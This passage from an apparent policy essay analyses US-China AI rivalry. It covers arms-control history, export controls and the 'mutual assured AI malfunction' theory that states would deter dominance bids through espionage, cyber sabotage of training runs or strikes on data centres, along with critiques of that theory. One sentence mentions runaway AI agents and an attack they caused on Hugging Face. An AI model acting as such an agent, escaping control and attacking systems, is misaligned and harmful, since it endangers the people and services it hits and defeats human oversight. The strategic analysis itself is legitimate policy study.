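That is roughly what happened with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed to put atomic energy under international control and give up its own weapons once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stop first and trust the Americans to follow. It refused, and tested a bomb three years later. The talks that did limit missiles began when the two sides were close to equal. This history counts against Anthropic's view, but two cases from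 one rivalry do not settle the question.

Beijing also objects to how the United States tries to stay ahead. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), a China Daily editorial published a week before the Shenzhen meeting, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. In theory, Washington could relax the controls in return for verified limits. Amodei rejects such a bargain. There is good reason to be wary of it, since China could keep the chips and break its promises. But if Washington will not relax the controls, Beijing's main gain from an agreement would be protection from an American accident. The CCP would have to take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously to find that enough.

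### The threat of sabotage

A government that thinks its rival is about to gain permanent dominance can try to sabotage the rival's project instead of signing a treaty or accepting defeat. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Schmidt and Wang are surprising co-authors, because both had used the Chinese threat to argue for more American spending on AI.

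Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone may die. Other states would therefore prefer to stop the project. They could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance. The three call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation fairly well.

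They want governments to make this balance more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, putting large data centres far from cities, and letting rivals check that a project is not an attempt to dominate. They do not ask anyone to stop competing, and they want the United States to make more of its own chips and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. But they criticise the idea of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it assumes that China would do nothing in response.

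#### Replies to the deterrence argument

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that the theory depends on rivals observing something that is hard to see. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but people outside a laboratory may not notice when its AI becomes decisive. A rival could attack too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfect information, and they proposed that rivals should refuse to tolerate fully automated AI research. Spies can at least look for this, though inspectors would find it the hardest development to distinguish from ordinary business.

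Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that sabotage would work reliably. Nuclear retaliation deters because its effect is certain and terrible, whereas a cyberattack might only delay a project by weeks. The developer could keep copies of its models, protect its data centres better and spread them out. Sabotage can also make a project larger and more secretive, as happened with Iraq's weapons programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

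Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would also be an act of war against a nuclear power. Leaders might threaten it and then not dare to do it, which would weaken the deterrent, or they might do it and lose control of what followed. Runaway agents add to the danger because a government that expects sabotage is more likely to mistake an accident they cause, such as the attack on Hugging Face, for the start of sabotage. The incident channel would be useful in that case even if the countries never agreed to slow down.

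#### What deterrence means for a commanding lead

If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a modest lead is fairly safe, but trying to make it permanent is not. They expect rivals to sabotage the kind of project Amodei forecast in January 2025, in which AI that improves itself lets the United States stay ahead for good. Anthropic now favours a lead of 12 to 24 months and has become wary of recursive self-improvement, so its current strategy is less provocative. But Beijing could not easily tell whether a lead was meant to buy time for safety or to disarm China, particularly if the best American models stayed secret.

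If the critics are right that sabotage would mostly fail, China could do little short of war to stop an American bid for dominance. That would make a commanding lead easier to achieve, but it would also leave only the United States' own caution to prevent a loss of control over AI, since no rival could interrupt a reckless project.

Deterrence and a treaty need much of the same information, because a country that can tell when a rival's AI project has become intolerable can also tell whether the project has broken an agreed limit. The United States could therefore make its lead less alarming by letting outsiders confirm to China that American companies were keeping to their own limits on how fast they develop AI. That would require revealing some information it now tries to keep from Chinese laboratories, and the best evidence would come from inside the companies, which also hold the secrets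 most worth stealing.
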